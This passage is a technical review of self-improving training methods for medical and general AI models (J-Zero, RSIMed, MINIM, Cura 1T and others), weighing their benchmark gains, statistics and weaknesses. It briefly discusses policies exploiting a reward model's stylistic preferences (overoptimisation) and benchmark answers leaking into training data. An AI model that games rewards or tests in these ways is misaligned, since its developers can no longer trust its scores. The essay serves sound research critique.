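With the 4-billion-parameter model, both of J-Zero's average scores rose every round until the training budget ran out at round ten. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at round two. Chu and colleagues stopped each run when either average began to fall, so they may have stopped R-Zero while its maths was still improving. In the original R-Zero experiments by Huang and colleagues, maths improved through round three.

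The maths results are good evidence that the gains extend beyond the training tasks. Under the generator's prompt, at most about one task in six should be a maths or logic problem, and no program checks the answers. J-Zero still raised the 4-billion-parameter model's maths average from 44.31 to 51.20, while R-Zero, which trains only on maths, reached 48.36.

The gains on open-ended tasks are less even. About two-thirds of the smaller model's rise comes from AlpacaEval, where its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo went from 6% to 29%. On the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, its win rate against a stronger opponent rose only from 2.5% to 4.8%.

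Both Qwen models were also base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer a request properly and then stop, which ordinary instruction training also teaches. When Chu and colleagues applied J-Zero to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had that training, the checkable score rose by 1.89 points and the open-ended score by 0.35. That model is smaller and from a different family, so its results can't be compared directly with Qwen's. But a hospital would normally start from an instruction-trained model, and the evidence that J-Zero improves such models is weak.

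The size of J-Zero's lead is also uncertain because the rival methods' results vary so much between papers. In the G-Zero experiments, R-Zero lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's strict instruction-following score from 43.07 to 37.56. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, R-Zero raised the score on the same test from 46.40 to 50.46. G-Zero's average score was higher than R-Zero's in the G-Zero paper but lower in Chu and colleagues' paper.

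### What the frozen reward model achieved

The frozen run was identical to the full system except that it skipped the third stage of each round. It levelled off after three rounds and finished 1.66 points below the full system on the checkable tests and 4.44 points below it on the open-ended ones. It still achieved 82% of J-Zero's gain on checkable tests and 60% on open-ended ones.

It also beat R-Zero by 3.08 and 3.71 points. So about two-thirds of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero on checkable tests, and a little under half on open-ended ones, doesn't depend on updating the reward model. Much of that portion probably comes from starting with a strong reward model.

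Chu and colleagues think the frozen run stopped improving because the policy reached the limit of what the reward model could distinguish. Their test with a smaller reward model doesn't fit this explanation well. According to Liu and colleagues, the smaller model, a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, averages 77.1 on seven tests of reward models, and the larger one averages 85.8. If the reward model's ability limited the policy, the smaller model should have produced a weaker one. Instead, the policy trained with the frozen smaller model scored slightly lower on checkable tasks (52.06) but more than three points higher on open-ended tasks (19.58) than the policy trained with the larger model.

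Overoptimisation is another possible explanation, and the frozen run's reward curve could help separate the two. If the reward model could no longer tell the answers apart, rewards should flatten along with the benchmark scores, but under overoptimisation they should keep rising.

Updating the smaller reward model also raised scores, by 0.56 points on checkable tests and 2.75 on open-ended ones. Updating helped with both reward models, and more on open-ended tasks each time, which is stronger evidence of a benefit than a single comparison, whatever the cause.

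### A reward model less swayed by style

To see whether the reward model itself improved, Chu and colleagues tested it on the benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Each item has a good answer and a bad one, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In Easy comparisons, the good answer has the more elaborate style. In Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the bad answer has the more elaborate style.

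Over ten rounds, average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Hard accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, Easy accuracy fell from 97.40% to 96.66%, and Normal accuracy changed by 0.01 points.

The Normal result suggests a narrower conclusion than Chu and colleagues' claim that the reward model became stronger where the policy needed it most. When style didn't indicate which answer was better, the reward model was no better at picking the good answer than before. It had learned to give style less weight, which helps when style is misleading and hurts slightly when style points the right way. That is still valuable, because a policy can easily exploit a preference for polish. It also counts against the worry that role and subtask pairs would teach the reward model to favour long answers.

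About two-thirds of the average gain comes from the benchmark's chat section, which has only 129 prompts. Those prompts are from AlpacaEval, which is also the test where J-Zero's policy improved most.

RM-Bench can't rule out reward drift because it tests the reward model on a fixed set of answers, while the policy's answers change during training. A direct test would compare the reward model's ranking of the policy's round-ten answers with an outside judge's ranking. Claude's comparisons tested the training labels instead.

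### How much data "zero data" includes

J-Zero receives no outside tasks or answers during training, but it starts with a Skywork reward model already trained on a large number of outside judgements. Skywork's developers started with 40 million preference pairs, largely from public datasets, and kept 26 million. People checked a small part under a strict protocol, and language models labelled many more using similar human-checked pairs as examples. J-Zero adds about one new pair for every 5,000 already used to train its reward model.

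In an early test, human filtering of the data raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those with written guidelines, search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2. A hospital that asked clinicians for quick, unaided choices might therefore get much less from their time.

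The benchmarks also supplied outside information, because their averages determined when each run stopped. J-Zero's scores never fell within its ten rounds, so this stopping rule probably affected the methods it was compared with more. Using the rule in a new field would require a reliable test in that field.

Models also graded the open-ended benchmarks. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model judged AlpacaEval and the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, and a Gemma model from Google judged the creative writing. A preference for Qwen's style should have little effect on the main comparison, because every method in it started from the same Qwen models. But a bias that the graders share with J-Zero's reward model could give J-Zero an advantage over R-Zero. For example, if the graders and the reward model both favour confident, well-organised prose, J-Zero trains its policy to write that way and R-Zero doesn't.

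Chu and colleagues tested policies of up to 8 billion parameters and didn't include any medical tasks. J-Zero shows that easily produced pairs can keep a strong reward model useful for longer, but it doesn't show that they can make a weak one strong. A medical version would therefore need a good reward model first, and the small vision-language models that Ding and colleagues tested were poor judges of medical answers without further training.

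Subtask pairs could also train the reward model to prefer worse diagnoses. Suppose a patient has blocked sinuses, coughs up blood and has failing kidneys. An answer assembled from three parts might give a common cause for each problem and look thorough. A direct answer might name granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels that can explain all three, but J-Zero would label the assembled answer as better.

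## RSIMed: rare-disease training tasks written from retrieved evidence

*RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), released in November, trains a model to diagnose rare diseases from hospital records. A generator writes each practice question and its answer key from passages of medical literature. With the key, a judge only has to decide whether two diagnoses mean the same thing, which is much easier than working out the diagnosis itself. The accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter policy rose from 33.4% to 51.6% and was still rising when training ended. However, much of that gain depended on first using supervised fine-tuning on labelled hospital cases. Without that step, reinforcement learning on generated tasks added only 1.6 points.

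The generator, the validator that checks its questions, and the judge are all frozen copies of the base model. Only the policy's weights change. The generator adapts through its prompt, which includes information about the policy's performance so far. RSIMed therefore tests the generating half of a closed loop with a fixed grader, and it can't show whether a reward model could safely learn inside the loop.

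### From a hospital admission to a practice question

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified hospital records. Dai and colleagues picked admissions whose diagnosis codes match an entry in Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. The training admissions are used both as labelled cases and as "seeds" for new questions.

1. The generator reads a seed admission without its recorded diagnosis and writes ten search queries, on subjects such as disease mechanisms, diagnostic criteria, side effects and similar-looking conditions.
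2. Each query retrieves the 16 closest passages from a library of 57 million entries, mostly PubMed abstracts and Wikipedia.
3. From these passages, the generator writes a multiple-choice or short-answer question with a reference answer.
4. The validator retrieves three passages for the finished question. It rejects questions that are badly formatted or incoherent, and answers that the passages directly contradict.
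5. The policy answers each accepted question eight times without seeing the passages. The judge scores the answers, and a variant of GRPO updates the policy.

The validator is lenient because Dai and colleagues wanted as much variety as possible, including questions at the edge of what the library covers. It accepts a question when the evidence is inconclusive, when the search finds nothing, and even when the validator itself fails to return a verdict. As a result, diseases with little literature, including many rare diseases, probably get the weakest check.

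Some of the retrieved evidence also contains little information, despite the size of the library. For a quarter of the generated tasks, the top-ranked passage came from WikiDoc, a medical encyclopedia whose entries in this library average about five words because most are only titles. The generator receives up to 160 passages per seed, so a title ranked first doesn't necessarily make the question worse.

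### What the policy gets rewarded for

The reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

reward = 0.20 × exact match + 0.10 × same disease + 0.05 × same level of detail + 0.25 × answer grade/5 + 0.15 × reasoning grade/5 + 0.20 × answer in a box + 0.05 × similarity to the key

The judge gives both grades on a scale from 1 to 5. Leaving out the small similarity term, a wrong diagnosis with excellent reasoning scores at most about 0.40. A right diagnosis with equally good reasoning scores 0.75 if its wording differs from the answer key and 0.95 if it matches. A right answer therefore clearly outscores a wrong one, which wasn't certain in MedGR².

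RSIMed aims for a 50% solve rate. The generator's prompt includes the ten most similar earlier questions, the policy's success rate on each, and the policy's accuracy over its latest 64 attempts. When accuracy is above 50%, RSIMed instructs the generator to draw finer clinical distinctions. When it is below 50%, RSIMed instructs the generator to use more precise wording, to make questions easier by removing ambiguity.

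This target is loose. Accuracy is measured over 64 attempts, which cover only eight questions at eight attempts each, so it varies a good deal by chance. Short answers count as right only if they match the key's wording, and the measure pools generated questions with labelled cases. After the first tenth of the run, pooled accuracy averaged 52% to 57%, but exact-match accuracy on the labelled cases alone only rose from 25% to 36%, so the generated questions must have been easier than the labelled cases.

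A separate test supports this. Dai and colleagues gave the untrained model questions written by its own frozen copy, and had GPT-5.5-Chat, an OpenAI model, grade the short answers by meaning. The untrained model correctly answered 94% of the multiple-choice questions and 79% of the short-answer ones. The average seems to stay near half partly because the pool mixes easy generated questions with hard real cases.

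### Four visits to one patient

The generator often reuses a seed, and Dai and colleagues follow one through four uses. The seed is an admission with epilepsy as the recorded diagnosis, and each use produced questions about alcohol withdrawal, a common cause of seizures. The generator first asked for the first-line class of drug, then what score on a withdrawal-severity scale should trigger a dose, then which benzodiazepine to choose for a patient with cirrhosis, and finally what to give when benzodiazepines fail.

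The questions become more specific, but this case may be unusually tidy, because Dai and colleagues chose it after reviewing all 129 seeds that the generator visited at least three times over at least half of the run. Alcohol withdrawal is also not a rare disease, and it is not the recorded diagnosis. All four questions are about treatment, whereas the test asks for a diagnosis.

In a sample of 1,584 generated tasks, 27% tested diagnosis, 23% disease mechanisms and 19% treatment. About 29% concerned the disease recorded for the seed and 25% a clinically linked condition, but 37% had no identifiable link to the seed's disease. The policy therefore trains on a broad range of medical tasks, only some of which resemble the test questions.

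### The main experiment

RL starts from a policy trained with SFT on the labelled cases. For SFT, the base model receives each case with its diagnosis and writes reasoning that leads to that diagnosis, and a filter removes any reasoning that mentions the supplied answer. The test set has 2,452 admissions, and GPT-5.5-Chat grades whether each answer names the right disease.

| Training of the 27B model | Accuracy | Accuracy after collapse |
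|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | – |
| SFT on labelled cases | 42.1% | – |
| SFT, then RL on labelled cases only | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| SFT, then RL on a static pool of 15,000 generated tasks | 44.1% | 35.9% |
| SFT, then RL with fresh tasks (RSIMed) | 51.6% | – |

After RL, the RSIMed model solved 329 cases that the SFT version had missed and failed 98 that the SFT version had solved, a net gain of 231 cases that is far too large to be sampling error. Accuracy rose almost linearly with compute, by about 3.9 points for every 325 hours on a current Nvidia training chip. A 9-billion-parameter model went from 26.1% to 28.8% with SFT and to 48.8% with RL.

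It is fairer to compare RSIMed with the peak scores of the two runs that collapsed, since anyone with a validation set would have stopped training there. By that measure, RSIMed leads RL on labelled cases by 5.3 points and the static pool by 7.5. Blood and immune disorders account for more than a third of its lead over RL on labelled cases, though they make up only 9% of the test. On endocrine and metabolic diseases, RL on labelled cases alone scored higher than RSIMed, with 46.4% against 41.3%.

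### Why fresh tasks might prevent a collapse

Dai and colleagues' explanation is that once the policy has learned what a fixed set of tasks contains, more training on it adds nothing. It could also do harm, because the policy can memorise the answer key to a question it has seen several times, and if the key is wrong, every repetition rewards the mistake again. When all eight answers to a familiar question are right, GRPO still magnifies the small differences in the judge's grades, so the policy drifts towards whatever the judge happens to score higher. With new questions, the answers continue to differ in correctness, and each wrong key affects training only once or twice.

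The published counts don't fit this explanation well, at least for the static pool. Dai and colleagues tested models at a fixed interval during training, 197 times in the main run and 32 times in the static-pool run. If the interval was the same, the static-pool run was about a sixth as long. The main run used roughly 44,000 generated tasks, so the static-pool run would have used about 7,000, less than half of its pool. The policy may well have started to decline before many tasks were repeated.

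Unstable training may also explain the collapses. The labelled-case run ended at 13.3%, less than half the untrained model's score. A policy that had only stopped learning or memorised its training cases would be unlikely to fall that far, so it may have stopped writing usable answers. Dai and colleagues used the same training settings for every run and had no computing budget to tune them. A smaller learning rate might have prevented both collapses.

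The static pool is also smaller than the set of fresh tasks and isn't adjusted to the policy's progress. Writing 44,000 tasks in advance and using each once could separate the effects of these two differences. If that run matched RSIMed, the feedback to the generator would be unnecessary.

### Generated tasks without the labelled warm start

Labelled cases stay in the training pool during RL, and they made up about a quarter of a random sample of accepted items. The 9.5 points that RL added after SFT therefore came from both real and generated cases. RL on the labelled cases alone added 4.2 points at its peak.

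A run that skipped SFT shows the effect of the generated tasks more clearly. Dai and colleagues describe it as RL on self-generated tasks, starting from the base weights. It raised accuracy from 33.4% to 35.0%. With 2,452 cases, each score has a standard error of just under one point. If the two samples were independent, the 1.6-point difference would have a standard error of 1.3 points.

Both models answered the same cases, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The gain is about 39 cases. If 400 answers switched between right and wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net change of √400 = 20, and 39 would be about two standard errors. If fewer switched, the evidence would be stronger. So the gain is probably real, but small. The untrained model reached 34.6% when it answered each case five times and took the most common diagnosis, so RL on generated tasks improved accuracy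 only slightly more than voting did.

The same kind of task raises the score by up to five points after SFT, perhaps mainly because the generated tasks keep training stable, which lets the policy learn from the labelled cases for longer. If so, new questions on an unrelated subject might help nearly as much, which would be easy to test.

### How many of the tasks were valid

GPT-5.5-Chat audited 200 accepted and 200 rejected items against newly retrieved references, without access to the validator's decisions. Of the accepted items, 147 were generated tasks and the rest were labelled cases. Excluding uncertain ratings, it rated 84.1% of these generated tasks as valid and the rest, about one in six, as faulty. R-Zero's majority votes were correct less often, though they were answers to maths problems. No clinician took part in the audit.

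The validator kept 99.1% of valid tasks, but we can't tell from that figure how many invalid ones it rejected. Of the tasks it accepted, 84.1% were valid, or 5.3 valid tasks for each invalid one. If it let through 80% of the invalid tasks, 81% of the tasks were already valid before validation. If it let through only 30%, it raised the valid share from 62% to 84.1%. In the first case, the high share of valid tasks would be due almost entirely to the retrieved passages, and the validator could be removed.

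The audit also pools tasks from the whole run. Comparing early tasks with late ones would show whether the keys get worse during training, as R-Zero's did.

### Stronger teachers, easier questions

Dai and colleagues repeated the run without SFT using tasks from four larger models. Accuracy reached 30.9% with tasks from Kimi-K2.6, 34.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 34.3% with GPT-5.5 and 34.4% with Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 35.0% when a frozen copy of the policy wrote the tasks. They conclude that the policy learns more from self-generated tasks than from those of stronger models. But the lead over Qwen3.5-397B is about 15 cases out of 2,452, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that a stronger generator brought no visible benefit here.

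The likely reason is that GPT-5.5 wrote questions that were too easy for this policy. The policy gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only 22% of GPT-5.5's short-answer tasks, compared with 36% of the self-generated ones. But some of that difference comes from dubious answer keys. Among tasks that GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all eight attempts, the figures are 22% and 31%.

One self-generated question shows how a task can look half-solved without being hard. It asks which catastrophic liver complication doctors want to avoid by not blocking a liver tumour's blood supply when the patient's portal vein is already closed. The reference answer is massive necrosis of the healthy liver. Four of the policy's eight answers were marked correct, and the other four were acute liver failure, which such necrosis causes. Many doctors would accept either, but GRPO would train the policy to favour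 the first as if the second were a medical error.

### Transfer beyond diagnosis

Dai and colleagues used HealthBench Professional to test whether the gains carry over. It contains 525 consultation, writing and research tasks with scoring rubrics written by physicians. The adjusted score corrects for answer length.

| Training of the 27B model | MIMIC-IV accuracy | HealthBench Professional, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, raw |
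|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 0.291 | 0.363 |
| SFT only | 42.1% | 0.290 | 0.368 |
| RL only | 35.0% | 0.303 | 0.376 |
| SFT, then RL | 51.6% | 0.280 | 0.349 |

The model that is best at diagnosis scores lowest of the four on HealthBench Professional. Dai and colleagues report an improvement from 0.291 to 0.303 as transfer, but that result is for the RL-only model, which is barely better at diagnosis than the untrained one. None of these models is clearly better at both diagnosis and HealthBench Professional.

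Neither change is large. Scores vary a lot from task to task. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 0.25 per task, the average difference over 525 tasks would have a standard error of 0.011, about the size of both the rise and the fall. Models trained on the teachers' tasks scored between 0.289 and 0.308.

The RL-only model improved mostly on difficult prompts, where its raw score rose by 0.024, compared with 0.002 on typical ones. On requests designed to draw out unsafe answers, its adjusted score rose from 0.030 to 0.047, which is still very low. In one example, a woman with diabetes has chest pain and a rising level of troponin, a marker of heart damage. The untrained model recommended discharge, while the trained one recommended another troponin test and advised against sending her home.

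A policy that has learned to end every answer with a single diagnosis may well write worse consultations and summaries, and SFT followed by RL trains that habit most strongly. Worse performance on those tasks would matter little to a hospital that wants only a diagnostic tool.

### One hospital and an uneven race

Every training and test admission comes from the same academic medical centre in the United States. The policy can learn how the centre's doctors write, which rare diseases are most common there and how its staff assign codes, all of which helps on the test. Dai and colleagues kept the test admissions out of task generation. But people with rare diseases often return to hospital, and if one patient's admissions were divided between the training and test sets, some test cases would be easier than they appear.

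The same caution applies to the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the best of which scored 39.9% at 38 times the estimated cost of running the trained 27B model. The GPT-5.6 models had no training on the task, whereas the RSIMed policy was trained on labelled cases from the same hospital. This matters because an admission can have several diagnoses, and labelled examples teach a model which kind the test counts as correct. After SFT alone, before training on any generated tasks, the policy already beat GPT-5.6 with 42.1%. So the comparison mostly shows the value of local labels. It would be fairer to give a GPT-5.6 model the same SFT, or even just a few dozen labelled examples in its prompt.

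### Answer keys from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) took its answer keys from documents before RSIMed did. One model plays both roles. As the generator, it reads a document and writes a question with an answer based on the text, and as the policy, it answers the question without seeing the document. The document gives the generator knowledge that the policy lacks, an advantage that neither copy of the model has in R-Zero.

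SPICE raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on 11 tests of maths and general reasoning from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero. In a separate experiment, the model scored 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them. The generator's reward mattered about as much. SPICE gives the highest reward to questions that the policy gets right half the time. When Liu and colleagues instead rewarded questions for being as hard as possible, as J-Zero does, the average fell from 44.9% to 40.7%.

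A target solve rate of 50% is safer here than in R-Zero, because answers are judged by whether they agree with a document, not just with one another. The generator can still misread the document. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, because a rule checks them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, replace the fixed collection of documents with the open web. Starting from a single label such as "medicine", the model divides the field into topics and subtopics, searches for pages on each and writes questions from them. It then returns more often to topics where its recent questions were neither too easy nor too hard. These are average accuracies, in per cent, on three sets of medical exam questions:

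| Qwen3 base model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 34.9 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| 8B | 40.2 | 45.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| 14B | 49.1 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 59.1 |

Writing tasks from retrieved documents worked better than inventing them without documents at every model size, but the benefit ranged from almost nothing to ten points. Some of the 8B gain may again come from learning the answer format. Li and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, and they had to rebuild SPICE because its code wasn't public. They caution that reliable automatic checks are hard to design for medicine, where several answers may be acceptable. RSIMed tries to address this with a judge, which can make mistakes.

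### A strict filter, or a measured gain

*Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter validator than RSIMed's. Its system, MedVLSynther, writes multiple-choice questions from figures and captions in open medical papers. A second model checks each question against a long list of criteria, and only 13,087 of 23,635 candidates passed. The system has no loop, because the question set stays fixed once it is complete.

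RL on 5,000 of these questions raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average on six medical image tests from 49.1% to 55.9%, but RL on all 13,087 raised it only to 55.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 53.5% to 57.6% with 5,000 questions and 58.2% with all of them. The benefit of a fixed set therefore levels off, as Dai and colleagues argue, but neither model collapsed like the one in their static-pool run. They present that run as the equivalent of MedVLSynther, but the two differ in the generator, the strictness of the filter and the type of task. Filtering the questions added 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger.

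Wang, Palangi and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalRSI*, avoid judging the generated material at all and measure what it does. Their model acts as an agent in an electronic record system, where it might look up a patient's magnesium level and order a replacement if it is low. From its own failures, the same model writes a short procedure or a piece of code to guide later attempts. The reward for this guidance is

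gain = average of (score with the guidance − score without it) − penalty for excessive length

The average gives equal weight to two groups, patients who need an order and patients who don't, so guidance can't score well by serving only the more common group. In the first five rounds, 29% of the guidance made the agent perform worse than it did with no guidance, which a judge reading the text might have missed.

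A 9-billion-parameter model improved from 36.9% to 85.1% on MedAgentBench, a test of such tasks, and from 20.0% to 66.1% on six task types it hadn't trained on. Guidance also goes out of date as the model changes. By the last round, guidance from the first round added only 3.9 points, while guidance written by the current model added 20.1. RSIMed's prompt gives its generator a milder form of this updating.

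A measured gain can't drift the way a learned reward can, but it still depends on labels, because a program scores each attempt against a reference answer. Wang and colleagues also trained the system on questions about records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, where it scored 89.0%. On a differently structured database from 160 other American hospitals, it scored 37.2%, 11 points higher than the untrained agent.

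## MINIM and Cura 1T: loops in which people check the results

RSIMed uses frozen models for grading, and no clinician reviewed its tasks. MINIM and Cura 1T, two other medical systems, include people in the loop. Clinicians rate the images that MINIM generates, and their ratings become the reward. In Cura 1T, a language model for healthcare, reviewers approve the plan for each round and later decide whether to keep the result. Both teams report large gains, but MINIM's most striking results depend on features that a clinician can't check by eye, and Cura 1T's reviewers judge it on the same benchmarks that guided its training data.

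### MINIM: ratings as the reward

*Self-improving generative foundation model for synthetic medical image generation and clinical applications* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) presents MINIM, a single model that generates many kinds of medical image from text descriptions. It builds on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. During training, the system adds random noise to real images, and the model learns to remove it using a caption and the image type. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and a caption. The training data included retinal photographs, OCT scans, chest X-rays, chest CT and brain MRI, and the team later added a private set of breast MRI scans.

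Clinicians then score generated images from 1 to 3 for quality and for agreement with the caption (*Generating synthetic medical data improves clinical applications*). RL uses these scores as its reward. A convincing picture of a healthy retina should therefore lose points if the caption names a disease.

Chen and Ng (2025) report in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Image Generation*, a commentary on the work, that 91% of the OCT images got the top score after RL. They don't give the share before RL, so the figure doesn't show how much the ratings helped. It also leaves little room for the scale to register further improvement. A clinician now has to look at about 11 images to find one below the top score, so each further hour of rating gives the model less to learn from.

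Neither the team's post nor the commentary gives the number of images the clinicians rated. At an assumed 20 seconds each, 1,000 ratings would take five and a half hours. RL often needs many more. A run of 1,000 updates with 64 images each would need 64,000 ratings, or about 356 hours. People usually reduce this work by training a model to predict the ratings, but that brings back a learned reward and its drift. The project's code page, *MINIM*, mentions a "filtering model" that vets images before diagnostic use. If that model learned from the ratings, the clinicians' judgement affects most images only through the model. *CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's clinical score instead of clinicians' ratings as the reward for generated images.

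### What the synthetic images added

Wang and colleagues used the images to train separate diagnostic models. They report average improvements of 12% on eye tasks, 15% on chest tasks, 13% on brain tasks and 17% on breast tasks. Chen and Ng give these accuracies for individual tasks:

| Task | Real images only | Real and synthetic | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from chest CT | 58% | 79% | Balanced |
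| EGFR mutation type from lung CT | 81.5% | 91.2% | 1 synthetic per real image |
| EGFR mutation type from lung CT | 81.5% | 95.4% | 5 synthetic per real image |
| HER2 status from breast MRI | 79.2% | 94.0% | 10 synthetic per real image |

Doctors use EGFR mutations in lung cancer and HER2 status in breast cancer to choose drugs. They normally test tumour tissue for both, because they can't reliably identify either from a scan. A clinician who rates a synthetic scan captioned "EGFR mutation" can confirm that it looks like a lung tumour, but not that it contains whatever faint pattern goes with the mutation. So for the two tasks with the highest final accuracies, clinicians check only the scans' realism, and the label that the diagnostic model learns is checked only in the final test on real patients with known results.

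The generator can learn what a mutated tumour looks like only from real scans of such tumours, so its images are variations on those patients' scans. These variations can stop a diagnostic model from memorising a small training set, much as rotating and cropping the real scans would. Comparing the generator with those simpler methods would show what it adds. The generator must also never train on the test patients, since its images could then expose the diagnostic model to those patients' features. Chen and Ng list overfitting among the remaining concerns.

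Neither the paper's abstract nor the commentary reports a gain on data from a hospital that supplied no training images. The abstract mentions better generation on "previously unseen data domains", but the code page's example is the breast MRI collection, which the team added to the training data. This example shows that MINIM can learn a new kind of image, but it doesn't show that a diagnostic model trained on MINIM's images works at other hospitals. The EGFR analysis was a retrospective simulation, and Wang and colleagues ask for validation in more diverse and prospective settings.

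Human checking is probably most worthwhile in a smaller experiment. Diagnostic models did poorly on retinal vasculitis, an inflammation of the eye's blood vessels, so clinicians selected synthetic OCT images of it to add to the training data. The code page mentions 100 to 500 added images per diagnosis. If a clinician keeps half of the candidates and spends 20 seconds on each, that takes between one and six hours. For a disease with visible signs, the clinician can also check that the label is correct. A quick look may still miss something. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* warns that synthetic images can match real ones statistically and still contain subtle, misleading artefacts. It recommends a stricter, blinded test in which specialists try to tell real images from synthetic ones.

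### Cura 1T: what people approve

The AI team at the company actAVA released *Cura 1T* (2026) in July. It starts from Kimi-K2.6, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. Each training round targets one skill.

1. A training agent, itself a language model, writes a plan that covers the target behaviour, the benchmarks, the data and the training settings. A person approves the plan.
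2. The agent trains a candidate model. It uses SFT as a cheap trial of the data, then RL, then a method called self-distillation.
3. The agent runs the benchmarks, reads the failed attempts and sorts them by cause.
4. It writes new training examples aimed at those causes. Automatic checks look at format, safety, personal information, duplicates and whether the examples cover the intended repair.
5. A person inspects the revised data and the candidate's results, and decides whether to keep the round, revert it, refine it further or deploy the model.

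People therefore judge plans, batches of data and whole models. The team doesn't describe anyone reading every example or correcting the reward during RL. It also doesn't say who the reviewers are, so it's unclear whether they include a clinician.

Much of the added data is synthetic. When the model reasons badly, a stronger model corrects the attempt, and the agent writes new questions that need the same reasoning. When the model lacks a fact, the agent retrieves documents and writes questions from them. When the model's answers leave things out, the agent writes a grading rubric and then answers that satisfy it. For work in electronic records, the agent invents new patients who need the same kinds of orders. The team doesn't report how much of the final mixture each kind of data makes up.

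Self-distillation minimises

L = average of log[π(y | x) / π_teacher(y | x, c)]

over the model's own answers y to a question x. Here c is extra information, such as a verified fact or a corrected attempt, which the teacher can see and the model in training can't. The loss reaches zero when the model answers without c exactly as the teacher answers with it. If c comes from a medical document, it anchors the training. If it is another model's mistaken correction, the mistake goes straight into the answers.

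### How often the reviewers mattered

The published record covers 12 rounds, of which reviewers kept seven and reverted five. Three of the reverted rounds had lowered the score on MedXpertQA, a set of expert exam questions, so a simple rule to keep only improvements would have rejected them too. One of the kept rounds raised the score from 96.7% to 97.3% by fixing a fault in the test setup, without changing any training data.

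The best case for human review comes from the rubric-graded HealthBench tests. One round raised the score from 50.3 to 60.1 on the Professional version and from 22.2 to 33.2 on the Hard version. A rule based on average scores would have kept that round, but it was reverted because scores on a subset of tasks had fallen by 25 and 51 points.

The amount of damage the round did is less certain, because the team doesn't explain how it chose the subset. Answers vary from run to run, so a subset made up of tasks that scored lower after retraining will show a large drop. A company post promoting *Cura 1T* calls the subset "held-out", but the paper calls it "the degraded subset". The fall is strong evidence of harm if the team picked the tasks before training, but if it picked them afterwards, part of the fall is an effect of the selection.

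To protect other skills, the agent mixes in examples of things the model already does well. The round-by-round tables, though, show only the skill in training. Regressions across skills become visible at the end, when the team trains one model on the combined data from all the loops:

| Benchmark | Kimi-K2.6 | Best kept round | Cura 1T | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (tasks in electronic records) | 84.7 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
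| HealthBench Professional | 50.3 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.2 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 31.5 |
| MedXpertQA, text | 48.4 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| MedXpertQA, with images | 67.2 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 77.1 |
| AgentClinic (simulated consultations) | 75.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

Combining the data did little harm and sometimes helped. The drop on MedAgentBench may not be a regression, because the rounds used a less random setting in which the untrained model also scored 3.6 points higher. The loss on AgentClinic is clearer in its larger set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* than in its average. Accuracy on those cases fell from 71.7% to 62.5%, though it stayed above the untrained model's 56.7%.

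The company's post advertises a lead on five of six benchmarks, but four of the leads are under half a point. On the text questions of MedXpertQA, each score has a standard error of about one point. The AgentClinic percentages are consistent with a total of 456 cases, which would make the lead over Claude Opus 4.8 a single case. The improvements over Kimi-K2.6 are much more convincing, except on AgentClinic, where the 19 extra correct diagnoses could be due to chance.

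### Training on the test's mistakes

The same benchmarks were used to find the failures, choose which rounds to keep, and measure the headline scores. Choosing among rounds has little effect on the scores by itself. MedXpertQA has 4,450 questions, so picking the highest-scoring of five equally good models would inflate the score by less than one point, compared with a reported gain of 8.6 points.

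Writing training data from failed test questions can inflate the score far more. One HealthBench question asks what medication "EROSTIN 10MG" is. Kimi-K2.6 couldn't identify it, while Cura 1T correctly identifies it as an antihistamine containing ebastine. The score on this question rises by the same amount whether the model has learned hundreds of obscure brand names or only this one. The agent can use rubrics and reference answers to write cases similar to a failed one. If those rubrics and answers come from the benchmark, paraphrases of its answer key can enter the training data. The team checks for duplicates but doesn't describe comparing the new examples with the test questions.

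Some repairs should carry over to new cases. The agent taught the model to fill in every required field of a referral and to gather evidence before committing to a diagnosis, which are useful habits in any clinic. But Cura 1T's 15.9-point gain on HealthBench Professional is suspiciously large compared with that of RSIMed, which didn't use the benchmark in training and gained at most 1.2 points. Overfitting is only one possible explanation, since the two systems started from different models and RSIMed aimed at diagnosis.

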